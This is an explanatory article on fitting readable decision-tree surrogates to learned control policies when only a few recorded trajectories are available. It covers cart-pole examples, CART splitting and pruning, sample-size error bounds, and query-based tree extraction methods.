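# Explaining a learned control policy from a small number of recorded trajectories

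## What is being explained, and when is the sample small?

A control policy is a rule for choosing an action in whatever situation a system is in. It might determine which way to push a cart, how far to open a valve, or whether to start a drug. Engineers write many such rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds the rule by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. The resulting rule often works well but is hard to understand because it is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

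The field of explainable reinforcement learning aims to describe what a learned control policy does in a form people can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. One common approach is to record the policy's choices and fit a small readable model to them, such as a short decision tree. Sometimes only a handful of recorded runs are available for this.

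### The cart-pole task

The basic terms are easiest to see in cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart on a track must keep a pole balanced. The details below come from the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, which belongs to a widely used library of test environments.

The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The two *actions* are a push to the left and a push to the right, both with the same fixed force. Each step earns a *reward* of one point. A run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches 500 steps (200 in an older version). At the start of every run, the simulator draws each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart begins near the middle with the pole almost upright.

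A *policy* maps each state to an action. (Some policies instead give each action a probability, but the simple case is enough here.) The *target policy* is the trained policy to be explained. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run in which that policy controls the cart from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward over the run. A policy that keeps the pole up for all 200 steps of the older version has a return of 200. The return does not fully describe a policy, because two policies can both score 200 and still push in opposite directions in many states.

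### From network to surrogate

Anyone with a neural policy's file can read every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. A modest network for cart-pole, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has four inputs, two outputs and 4,480 weights. No weight can be interpreted alone, because its contribution depends on which other units are active, and that changes from state to state. Networks in applied work are larger. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to set the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm. The policy takes only five inputs, but its network has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone.

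Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORCAID* that this kind of opacity makes a policy hard to verify as well as hard to understand. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which calls for the instructions for high-risk systems to include information relevant to explaining their output.

The usual workaround is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that a person can read and that reproduces the target policy's actions as closely as it can. For cart-pole, a decision tree might push right if the pole leans right and isn't already swinging back fast. Anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand can check a rule like that. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a tree from a learned cart-pole controller and argued that a tree which approximates the original well also mirrors its computation. But the tree is fitted only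 to match the controller's actions, which doesn't guarantee that it computes them the same way.

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's actions match the target policy's actions on a stated set of states. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses the word differently, for a test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A high score on that test does not show whether a decision tree picks the same actions as the network.

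Fidelity also differs from return, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure the two separately. A surrogate may balance the pole even if it disagrees with the target policy in many states where either push would work. It may also agree with the policy in almost every state but drop the pole because it disagrees in the few where the choice matters.

### Explaining a policy or replacing it

Much of the work on readable policies aims instead to produce a controller that people can both read and use. One approach is to train a readable policy from the start, without an opaque network. Saulières lists 54 works that do this and 34 that fit a surrogate to an existing policy. Half of those 34 use decision trees.

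The two aims are easy to confuse because the second can use the methods of the first. In the wind-farm study, for example, Bruninx and colleagues trained a network and then fitted a readable model to its actions. The model adds up a set of curves, each depending on one or two inputs. It contained an effect that a market expert could not justify. When the farm had so far produced more than its schedule in the current 15-minute settlement period, the model raised the power setting further, even where the surplus came from a bad wind forecast and the grid had no use for it. The researchers replaced this effect with a narrower one, which slightly reduced the share of variation in the network's actions that the model reproduced, from 0.61 to 0.57.

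This repair is sensible for a controller that somebody has to defend to a grid operator. In a simulation on six months of real data, the final readable controller cut the farm's imbalance costs by 82%, compared with 93% for the network and 54% for the price-threshold rule common in industry. But the same edit would be a mistake in an explanation of the network, because a reader needs to know if the network chases its own forecast errors.

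*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) is an in-between case. Its goal is to interpret a trained expert policy using a transparent surrogate, such as a linear rule. Because a simple model can usually imitate only part of a complex policy, the method prioritises the parts that matter most for return. The surrogate then shows what makes the policy successful, but it may leave out the policy's behaviour in low-stakes states. Whether that matters depends on the question, and it probably would to someone looking for odd behaviour.

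### The whole policy or a single action

An answer to "Why did the policy push left just then?" explains one action in one state. It might name the inputs that influenced the action most, or give the smallest change to the state that would have changed the action. An answer to "How does the policy balance the pole?" has to cover every state the policy is likely to encounter. Saulières classifies explanations by what they explain and adds a middle category for explanations of one particular sequence of interactions.

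A surrogate explains the whole policy and can also explain single actions. In a surrogate tree, the path for a given state shows how the tree reaches its action. This path is the surrogate's own, so it is informative about the target policy only to the extent that the surrogate is right about that state. Getting from single-action explanations to an explanation of the whole policy is harder, because a set of them, one per recorded state, does not provide a rule for the next state. Some methods therefore supply both. *ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values (a scheme from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors) to compute how much each feature contributed to the action in each visited state, and separately fits decision trees and linear models to the full set of recorded choices.

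### Three levels of access

How good a surrogate can be depends heavily on what the investigator can do with the target policy. Most cases fall into one of three situations.

At the first level, the investigator has **only recorded trajectories**, a log of states and actions, and cannot collect more. Cheng and colleagues name healthcare, autonomous driving and industrial control as areas where new interaction with the environment can be too expensive, risky or impractical. At a chemical plant in Japan, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has run a distillation column for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by the system's vendor, Yokogawa. An outside auditor who had the column's logs, but neither the controller nor a model of the plant, would be at this level. *Explaining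 Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) works from this kind of data. It takes execution traces of a neural policy and a formal description of the task, and produces logical rules that approximate the policy.

Clinical research has worked with fixed records the longest, though it studies the decisions of doctors, not trained policies. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) models decisions in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease without knowledge of how patients' conditions evolve or the ability to experiment. *POETREE* (2022) fits decision trees to patient trajectories under the same restriction, on the ground that trying out policies on patients would be unethical and impractical. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a tree-structured model to treatment choices in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis.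 Fitting a model to a trained policy's recorded decisions is almost the same problem. One difference is that a doctor may act on information missing from the record, whereas a trained policy has a definite list of inputs, all of which a log can in principle contain.

With **query access**, the investigator can give the target policy any state and observe the action it chooses. A stored network is enough for this, since the investigator can enter, for example, the four numbers that describe a state and read off whether the action is left or right. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) states the general problem as learning a readable approximation of a function from a set of example inputs and black-box access to the function. Engineers also query policies more informally. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025),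 a study of industrial compressed-air systems, the researchers feed a trained policy hand-designed states to see, for instance, at what point it switches a compressor on.

Querying a policy on recorded states shows what it would choose, but not what would happen if its choices were followed. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then ran the policy on the recorded states of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started the drug in 87% of these patients, while the doctors had started it in 31%. No patient was treated on the policy's advice, so the records do not contain the states that would have followed, and the researchers had to estimate the policy's results by reweighting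 what the doctors had done.

**Simulator access.** The investigator can run the target policy or a surrogate in the environment and collect new trajectories. A simulated robot is the typical case, and cart-pole is a very small example. *ReShap* runs the trained policy for a chosen number of episodes and records every state and action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues run the policy, add noise to the states it visited, query it on the altered states, and repeat the process as the surrogate improves.

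The level of access depends on who is investigating the policy. The auditor with the distillation logs has the lowest level, while the team that built the controller trained it on a simulator made from plant data and went back to training when its behaviour was hard to explain. The levels also don't always build on one another. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical study of copying an expert from demonstrations, includes a setting in which the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to every action but has only a fixed set of expert trajectories. With cart-pole, this would mean having the simulator and five old recordings after the network had been lost. The investigator could run a surrogate in the simulator as often as they liked, but could not find out what the target policy would have done in the new states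 the surrogate reached.

### Counting runs as well as states

Five recorded runs of cart-pole, each 200 steps long, contain 1,000 states labelled with actions, which can be used to fit a small tree. These examples are far from independent, because each state follows from the one before and neighbouring states are nearly identical. The only randomness in cart-pole is in the starting state, which consists of four numbers. If the policy always gives the same action in the same state, those numbers determine the rest of the run, so all 1,000 examples follow from twenty random numbers.

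Those twenty numbers also span a narrow range. The pole starts at most 0.05 radians from upright, which is just under 3 degrees and less than a quarter of the 12 degrees at which a run ends. A competent policy will then mostly keep it near upright, so the recordings may never show what the policy would do with the pole leaning 10 degrees and falling. Longer runs of the same kind add more examples of the pole nearly upright.

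Rajaraman and colleagues count data in trajectories for a related reason. They consider a task with a finite number of states, a target policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and a learner that copies the recorded action wherever there is one. On the states the target policy visits, the learner's expected rate of disagreement with it is at most of the order of the number of states divided by the number of independent trajectories. This worst-case bound does not depend on the length of the trajectories, though longer ones may well help in a particular task.

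The plant and the hospital are at opposite ends of this scale. The distillation policy's first long test ran for 840 hours without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2023). Operators had been adjusting the column's two valves about every 15 minutes. At that rate, the test contains about 3,360 decisions, all in one trajectory and all in winter. The outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the following year, and a surrogate fitted only to those 35 days would have had no example of a summer afternoon. In the vasopressin study, each hospital stay is a separate trajectory of at most 120 hourly states, and the policy's training records contain 3,608 such trajectories, from patients who fell ill separately.

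How much a shortage of runs matters depends on what the investigator can access. Someone with the simulator and the network can quickly generate another thousand cart-pole runs, though each run may take much more time or effort on a slow simulator or a physical robot. Someone who can only query the policy can label as many states as they like, but still has only five runs as evidence of which states the policy actually meets. Someone who has only the log must fit the surrogate to some of those five runs and set the rest aside to test it.

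## How is a decision tree fitted to recorded behaviour?

The standard algorithm for fitting a decision tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors set out in a 1984 book. It needs only recorded states and actions, so an investigator can use it without access to the policy or a simulator. The account below follows *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn. Several studies of trained policies use the library's version of CART.

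### From trajectories to a table

The investigator first turns the recorded runs into a table. Each time step becomes a row, with one column for each number in the state and a last column for the action the target policy chose. CART ignores the order of the rows and treats a run of 200 steps as 200 separate examples. A column with the run number is still useful because it lets the investigator set aside whole runs for testing.

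Each question in a CART tree compares one column with a fixed number, so the choice of columns limits what the tree can express. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to the recorded behaviour of vehicles in a traffic simulator, where a hand-written controller set each vehicle's acceleration. They built 308 candidate columns from the raw positions and speeds, such as the distance to the next junction, and used CART to select the useful ones. They also tried a plausible set of columns that described only nearby vehicles. Without information about junctions, the resulting tree was less accurate and drove very badly.

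Records dominated by one action cause a different problem. If a policy leaves a valve alone in 97% of steps, a tree that always predicts this will match the policy 97% of the time without explaining when the policy moves the valve. scikit-learn's documentation recommends balancing the actions before fitting, for instance by giving rare ones more weight. Rare actions then count for more than they do in normal operation, so the investigator should still measure fidelity on unbalanced states.

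### Choosing the first question

Here are ten invented rows from a cart-pole log. Negative numbers mean the pole leans or swings to the left. The table leaves out the cart's position and velocity to keep the example small.

| Row | Angle (degrees) | Angular velocity (degrees per second) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −30 | left |
| 2 | 2.0 | −22 | left |
| 3 | 4.0 | −16 | right |
| 4 | −1.5 | −10 | left |
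| 5 | −0.3 | −4 | left |
| 6 | 1.1 | 4 | right |
| 7 | −1.2 | 9 | right |
| 8 | −4.0 | 15 | left |
| 9 | −2.0 | 21 | right |
| 10 | 0.3 | 28 | right |

CART looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the left pushes from the right pushes. It compares questions by how mixed the resulting groups of rows are, usually measured by *Gini impurity*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. This equals the chance that two rows drawn at random from a group (with replacement) have different actions. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0. The full table has five left pushes and five right pushes, so its impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, the highest possible value with two actions.

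CART finds candidate questions by sorting each column and placing a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. Each of the two columns here has ten different values and so gives nine thresholds, for a total of 18 candidates. For each candidate, CART divides the rows into two groups, computes each group's impurity, and averages the two, weighted by number of rows.

The answer to "Is the angular velocity at most 0?" is yes for rows 1 to 5, which contain four left pushes and one right push. Their impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. Rows 6 to 10 contain one left push and four right pushes, so their impurity is also 0.32, as is the weighted average.

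The best question about the angle also has a threshold of 0. Six rows fall on the "yes" side, with four left pushes and two right (impurity 0.444), and four rows fall on the "no" side, with one left and three right (impurity 0.375). The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.375, or about 0.417. The question about angular velocity gives purer groups, so CART puts it first.

### Growing the tree and reading it

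CART then repeats the search inside each group. In rows 1 to 5 the only right push is row 3, where the pole leans 4 degrees to the right. None of the other four rows leans further right than 2 degrees, so a threshold of 3 separates them perfectly. In rows 6 to 10 the only left push is row 8, where the pole leans 4 degrees to the left, and a threshold of −3 isolates it. Every group now contains a single action, and the tree is complete:

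- **Angular velocity at most 0:** push left if the angle is at most 3 degrees, otherwise push right.
- **Angular velocity above 0:** push left if the angle is at most −3 degrees, otherwise push right.

A reader can find the tree's action for a state by starting at the first question and following the answers. If the pole leans 1 degree to the left and swings right at 12 degrees per second, the angular velocity is above 0, so the second line applies. The angle, −1, is above −3, so the action is a push to the right. If the pole leaned 5 degrees to the left with the same swing, the action would be a push to the left. The rule is to push in the direction the pole is swinging unless it leans more than 3 degrees the other way.

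A reader can also check which features a tree uses. In a 2017 study, Bastani and colleagues read a 15-node tree for a learned cart-pole policy and noticed that the action depended on the cart's position, which in theory it should not, and that the rules for left and right were not symmetric. They traced both patterns to the simulation, which always started from a similar position and in which the pole typically fell to the left at first. They also confirmed that both patterns were present in the policy itself, which matters because a tree fitted to a narrow set of states could show a pattern that the policy doesn't have.

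The small tree above is more specific than ten rows can justify. Any threshold between 2 and 4 degrees would separate row 3 equally well, and 3 is only the midpoint. Each exception also depends on a single row. Row 3 correctly records that the policy pushed right, but we can't tell from one row how far the exception extends, and CART extrapolated the rest.

Stopping rules limit this kind of guesswork. The investigator can cap the depth of the tree (the number of questions on its longest path) or require a minimum number of rows in each *leaf*, the end of a path where the tree gives an action. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of 3 and five rows per leaf, but adds that one row per leaf is often best when there are few possible actions. With a minimum of five, the example tree stops after its first question. Its only rule is then to push the way the pole is swinging,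 which matches eight of the ten rows.

### Early choices and lost rows

CART is *greedy*, meaning that it picks each question for the immediate drop in impurity and doesn't revisit the choice. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes it hard to recover from an early mistake. Suppose a policy pushes right whenever the angle and the cart's position have the same sign, and left otherwise. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, asking about either sign alone doesn't reduce the impurity, but a tree that asks about both describes the policy exactly. Searching for the best possible tree would avoid this problem, but that search is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

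When the table is small, removing a few rows can change the tree's first question. Without rows 7 and 9 of the example, the best split on angle has an impurity of 0.19 and the best split on angular velocity 0.36, so the tree now starts with the angle. Someone who read the order of the questions as the policy's order of priorities would draw opposite conclusions from the full and reduced tables.

*CDT* (2020), which tests a related type of tree, argues for this reason that fidelity alone does not make an interpretation reliable, and it also compares trees from repeated fits. An investigator with five runs can do something similar by fitting five trees, leaving out a different run each time, and placing more trust in the questions that recur across the trees.

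### Actions that are numbers

Many controllers output an amount, such as a force or a valve setting. For these, each leaf of a CART tree predicts the average action of its rows, and CART measures how mixed a group is with squared error instead of Gini impurity.

Suppose four rows, in order of angle, have forces of −3, −1, 2 and 6. Their average is 1, and their error, the mean squared distance from that average, is 11.5. A threshold in the middle splits them into a group with average −2 and error 1 and a group with average 4 and error 4. The weighted error is 2.5, which is lower than either of the other two possible thresholds gives.

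The fitted tree has one fixed action per leaf, so its output changes in steps. If the policy's force rises smoothly with the angle, a close match needs many leaves. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) fitted a tree to a network that controls a simulated running robot with continuous actions. The tree earned a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Trees with slanted splits, or with a formula in each leaf, can be smaller. A tree with fixed actions also repeats the action of its outermost leaf for any pole leaning further than those in the log.

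### Why small samples call for small trees

With enough questions, CART can fit any table perfectly, as long as no two identical states have different actions. A perfect fit to the recorded rows is therefore weak evidence that the tree will match the policy elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how many different trees the algorithm could have chosen from, and a standard result in learning theory quantifies the relationship. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* gives a short proof.

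Suppose a tree disagrees with the policy on more than a share ε of the states that the policy visits. The chance that it nonetheless agrees on n independently drawn states is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no larger than e^(−nε). If the algorithm can choose among |H| different trees, the chance that at least one tree this bad fits all n states is at most |H| × e^(−nε). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, a tree that fits all n states perfectly has an error of at most

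(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

To count the possible trees, suppose there are four features, each with 50 thresholds fixed in advance, so each question has 200 possible forms. A full tree of depth 2 has three questions and four leaves, and each leaf holds one of two actions. There are therefore 200³ × 2⁴, or 128 million, possible trees, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 18.7. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the bound for 100 states is (18.7 + 3.0)/100, or about 22%.

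In *Learning Theory*, Guestrin (2013) counts deeper trees by recursion. A tree of depth k + 1 consists of a first question, which is one of 200 possible questions, and two trees of depth k, so the number of possible trees of depth k + 1 is 200 times the square of the number for depth k. The logarithm of this number roughly doubles with each level, and so does the number of states needed for the same guarantee.

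| Depth of the full tree | Leaves | Error bound, n = 100 | Error bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 22% | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 46% | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 32 | none below 100% | 19% |

These are worst-case limits, and a tree of depth 5 fitted to 100 states may do much better than its bound. The table shows what the sample alone can guarantee. A sample of 100 states gives some guarantee for a tree with one or two levels of questions, but almost none for a tree with four.

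The calculation also has two conditions that real logs rarely meet. First, the count above needs a list of thresholds fixed beforehand, whereas CART takes its thresholds from the data. An investigator could satisfy this condition by rounding each feature to a fixed grid. Second, the tree must fit the recorded states perfectly. If it makes some errors, Mohri gives a looser bound, which for depth 2 and 100 states is the error rate on those states plus about 33 percentage points.

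Most importantly, the bound assumes independent states, but consecutive steps of one run are far from independent. An investigator with five cart-pole runs could get independent states by keeping one randomly chosen state from each run, but that would leave n = 5, which is too few for a useful bound on even a single question.

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares trees of depths 2 to 9 on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to reach a hilltop, and finds that extra depth does not always improve fidelity or performance. A tree may also need very few questions to do the task. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also moves to the right, the 2018 study by Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with one question and two leaves earned the full return of 200, although this does not show that the tree closely copies the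 network.

### Pruning a tree that has grown too large

Stopping early can miss a useful question that lies below one that looks useless. CART instead grows a large tree and then cuts it back. For each possible cut-down tree, *minimal cost-complexity pruning* adds a penalty α for every leaf to the error rate on the fitting data, and it keeps the tree with the lowest total.

In the cart-pole example, a tree's score is its error rate plus α for each leaf, and lower is better. The full tree has four leaves and no errors, so it scores 4α. The tree with one question has two leaves and gets two of the ten rows wrong, so it scores 0.2 + 2α. A single leaf with no questions gets half the rows wrong and scores 0.5 + α. The full tree has the lowest score when α is below 0.1, the one-question tree when α is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the single leaf when α is above 0.3. (scikit-learn uses impurity in place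 of the error rate, which moves the two crossover points to 0.16 and 0.18.) The investigator usually picks α by testing the candidate trees on separate states. This is a problem when there are only a few runs, because those used to choose α are no longer available for fitting or for the final test.

Bewley and colleagues followed this procedure on their traffic data, growing each tree until every leaf was pure, pruning it in stages, and testing several of the results on held-out states. Even the smallest trees they tested matched the controller's choices more than 90% of the time on average, and the next smallest more than 95%. Moderately pruned trees also seemed to cause fewer collisions and traffic jams than the largest ones, possibly because a tree with fewer leaves changes a vehicle's acceleration less often. But these trees were fitted to 125,000 rows, so the result doesn't show how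 pruning works on a small log.

Green and Sheppard's *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* measures how pruning affects fidelity. Each leaf of their trees contains a linear formula that predicts *Q-values*, a network's estimates of the future reward from each action. The paper uses "fidelity" in a different sense, to mean the median gap between the tree's estimates and the network's, so lower is better.

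They grew each tree on 30,000 recorded steps and then pruned it using another 30,000, cutting any branch that predicted the new steps worse than the node above it. For one of their two cart-pole networks, pruning reduced the average number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median gap from 3.30 to 1.20. For the other, the average number of leaves fell from 117 to 85 and the median gap from 1.60 to 1.42. The gap also narrowed on mountain car and barely changed on a third task. A rule that stopped splitting early had no noticeable effect on the number of leaves on cart-pole.

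The closer estimates did not reliably bring better control. For the network where pruning improved fidelity most, the pruned tree kept the pole up for about 17 steps, compared with 19 for the unpruned tree, 21 for random pushes and 500 for the network itself. For the other network, pruning increased the tree's time from about 54 steps to 62. The action depends only on which of the two estimates is larger, so a tree can match both closely and still choose the wrong action. Agreement on actions is the more direct measure of how well a tree explains what the policy does. The study also used as many fresh steps for pruning as for fitting, which someone with five recorded runs could not do.

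Other pruning methods aim at return. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to trained networks and then simplified them. One step is harmless for any purpose. If two neighbouring leaves give the same action, merging them changes no prediction. (CART often produces such pairs, because splitting a group of six left pushes and four right can lower the impurity even if left remains the majority on both sides.)

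Their main pruning method is riskier for an explanation, because a rarely used branch may be the odd behaviour an auditor is looking for. The method runs the tree in the simulator, counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and keeps the cut if the return stays high enough. One pruning step reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On most tasks, the return held up as pruning continued, then dropped sharply past a certain point.

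On one version of a moon-landing task, Ringer and Tokic found that the unpruned tree scored 233, while the network it copied scored 149. With a gap that large, the tree must be acting differently from the network in at least some states.

### Fidelity and the number of runs

A curve of fidelity against the number of runs used for fitting would be most useful to someone with only a few recordings, but published curves of this kind are hard to find. The closest results are in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020), which varied the number of states, not runs, used for fitting on cart-pole and got dependable results with 5,000 and 10,000 states. Its trees also use curved boundaries, which CART cannot produce.

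For mountain car, they report that the 10,000 states came from 92 successful runs. A tree with two curved rules disagreed with the policy in about 8% of states but still reached the hilltop in 99.8% of attempts. Bastani and colleagues (2017) fitted ordinary CART trees to just 100 mountain-car states. Those trees matched the policy on 78.6% of the test states, compared with 81.3% for a method that also queried the policy on new states. The two studies used different policies and types of tree, so their results can't be combined to show how agreement with the policy changes with the number of states.

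The variety of the runs probably matters as much as their number. Bewley and colleagues fitted some trees to data from just one of five road layouts each. Trees fitted to the largest layout worked well on the others, while trees fitted to the smallest did poorly, apparently because its traffic never produced some of the situations the controller had rules for.

An investigator can draw a rough curve by fitting trees to one, two and then three runs, and measuring how often each tree agrees with the policy on the same held-out run. If agreement is still rising with the last run added, more runs would probably help. If the curve is flat, the tree may have captured the policy, or all the runs may cover the same narrow range of states, as they tend to in cart-pole when every run starts with the pole almost upright.

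## How can queries to the policy make up for missing data?

In the ten cart-pole rows in the previous section, the policy pushed left at a lean of 2 degrees and right at a lean of 4, so the threshold lies somewhere between them. Someone who can query the policy can narrow this range by entering a state with a lean of 3 degrees and observing the push. If the policy pushes left, the threshold is between 3 and 4, and the next state to try has a lean of 3.5. Each query halves the range, so eight queries narrow it from 2 degrees to less than 0.01.

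*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-threshold problem like this to show how many fewer examples a learner needs when it can choose them. The paper is about attackers who copy a commercial model by sending it inputs, which is technically close to fitting a surrogate. To place a threshold with an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε randomly drawn examples, but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 100 random examples or 7 chosen ones.

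But halving finds the boundary along only one line at a time. The search above holds the cart's position, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity fixed, and the boundary may be elsewhere when the pole swings faster. A tree applies one threshold to every state that reaches a question, so the best threshold depends on which states are common there. Only the recorded runs show which states are common, since the policy returns an action for any four numbers, even those for states it would never reach. Methods with query access therefore use the few recorded states to choose where to query the policy, and collect as many labels as they need.

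### Drawing new states inside the tree

Bastani and colleagues built their 2017 algorithm on this division of labour. It needs the recorded states, query access, a maximum tree size and a sample size n, and it works as follows:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the recorded states. This describes them as a blend of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own weight and its own centre and spread for every feature.
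2. Start with a tree that has no questions and always gives the most common action.
3. For each leaf, draw n new states from the mixture, restricted to states that would reach that leaf.
4. Query the policy on the new states to label them with actions.
5. Find the question that most reduces the Gini impurity of these states, as CART does.
6. Split the leaf with the largest reduction, weighting each leaf by how often states reach it. Give the two new leaves their most common actions, and return to step 3 until the tree reaches its maximum size or no question helps.

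In symbols, let f be the policy, x a state drawn from the mixture, and C the conditions on the path to a leaf. The leaf's weighted impurity is

H(C) = Pr(C) × (1 − Σ Pr(f(x) = a | C)²),

where the sum runs over the actions a. A question's gain is H(C) minus the weighted impurities of the two groups it creates. The algorithm estimates these quantities from the n labelled states.

Because of the factor Pr(C), a leaf that only one state in a thousand reaches is split late, even if its actions are very mixed. This suits a short summary of the policy's usual behaviour, but not a search for rare, unusual behaviour.

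Step 3 distinguishes this method from generating a large table and running CART on it. Suppose the mixture describes the pole's angle with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. An "upright" curve centred on 0 degrees has 80% of the weight, and a "leaning" curve centred on 4 degrees has 20%. A leaf that requires an angle above 3 degrees contains about 7% of the upright curve and 69% of the leaning one. Multiplying these shares by the weights gives 0.053 and 0.138, so the algorithm picks the leaning curve 72% of the time and the upright one 28%. It then draws an angle from the part of the chosen curve above 3 degrees, so every draw lands in the leaf.

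With four features, the algorithm does the same for each feature separately. It can do this because each cloud treats its features as independent. This assumption keeps the sampling simple, but it is also the method's main weakness.

### TREPAN and born-again trees

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree by querying a trained neural network. The network labels both its own training examples and new ones that TREPAN generates. In an ordinary tree, each question divides the data further, so questions near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question, and generates new ones when there are too few recorded ones.

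The method also expands the tree first where it could correct the most errors. It scores each node by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those that the tree still gets wrong, then expands the node with the highest score. The question at a node can combine several conditions, such as "do at least two of these three hold?". The method stops splitting a node when there is a high probability that nearly all examples there belong to one class.

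Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification problems, including heart disease and votes in the US Congress. With at most 15 questions per tree, the trees matched the networks' predictions on 86% to 96% of test examples. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions on average, while trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm fitted directly to the data had 155 and were slightly less accurate.

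*Born-again trees*, which Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, also learn from new examples labelled by a complex model. According to Bastani and colleagues, the algorithm gets the examples for each node by rejection sampling, which means it draws from the whole distribution and discards the draws that don't reach that node. In the example with two bell curves, about 19% of draws would be kept. After five questions that each let half the states through, about 3% would be kept, so collecting 200 usable states would take about 6,400 draws.

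Bastani and colleagues had the born-again algorithm draw from the same mixture as their own method, so the comparison mostly tests the sampling. Their trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees and CART trees at every size they tried, both for a diabetes model and for cart-pole. They think their trees did better than born-again trees because the latter get too few new examples at their deeper nodes.

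### How much the queries helped

The cart-pole experiment used 100 states for fitting, another 100 for testing, and n = 200. Its policy came from dividing the state space into cells and computing the best action from estimates of how the system moves between them, not from a neural network. An algorithm that only queries the policy can ignore how the policy was built, although boundaries that follow a grid probably suit a decision tree.

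The table compares the method with CART on held-out states in three control tasks. The cart-pole figures are for trees with 31 nodes and come from *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers. The pendulum task is measured by squared error, where lower is better, because the policy applies a turning force of varying strength.

| Task | Recorded states | CART | With queries |
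|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100 | 83.8% agreement | 86.8% agreement |
| Mountain car | 100 | 78.6% agreement | 81.3% agreement |
| Pendulum | 100 | 1.66 squared error | 0.56 squared error |

On the pendulum, queries cut the error by about two thirds. On the other two tasks, they improved agreement with the policy by only around three states in every 100. For cart-pole, though, the tree built with queries was much better at control, with an estimated return of 190 out of 200, compared with 35.6 for the CART tree.

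A much smaller tree, with seven nodes, still scored 152.3. Its rule is short enough to remember: push right when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071 (in the simulator's units), otherwise push left.

The evidence is mixed on whether queries help most where records are fewest. Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees from medical models and measured agreement with an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. With 97 prostate-cancer patients, queries raised agreement with a random forest (a model that combines many trees) from 0.818 to 0.900. Agreement with a neural network trained on the same patients rose only from 0.820 to 0.842. With 366 dermatology patients, agreement rose by 0.003 for the forest and 0.033 for the network. A cleaner test would vary the number of recorded states within a single task.

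### What unlimited queries would give

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the *exact greedy tree*, which is the tree the algorithm would build if it knew every probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. For any small ε and δ that the investigator picks, there is an n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees give the same action in at least a fraction 1 − ε of states drawn from the mixture.

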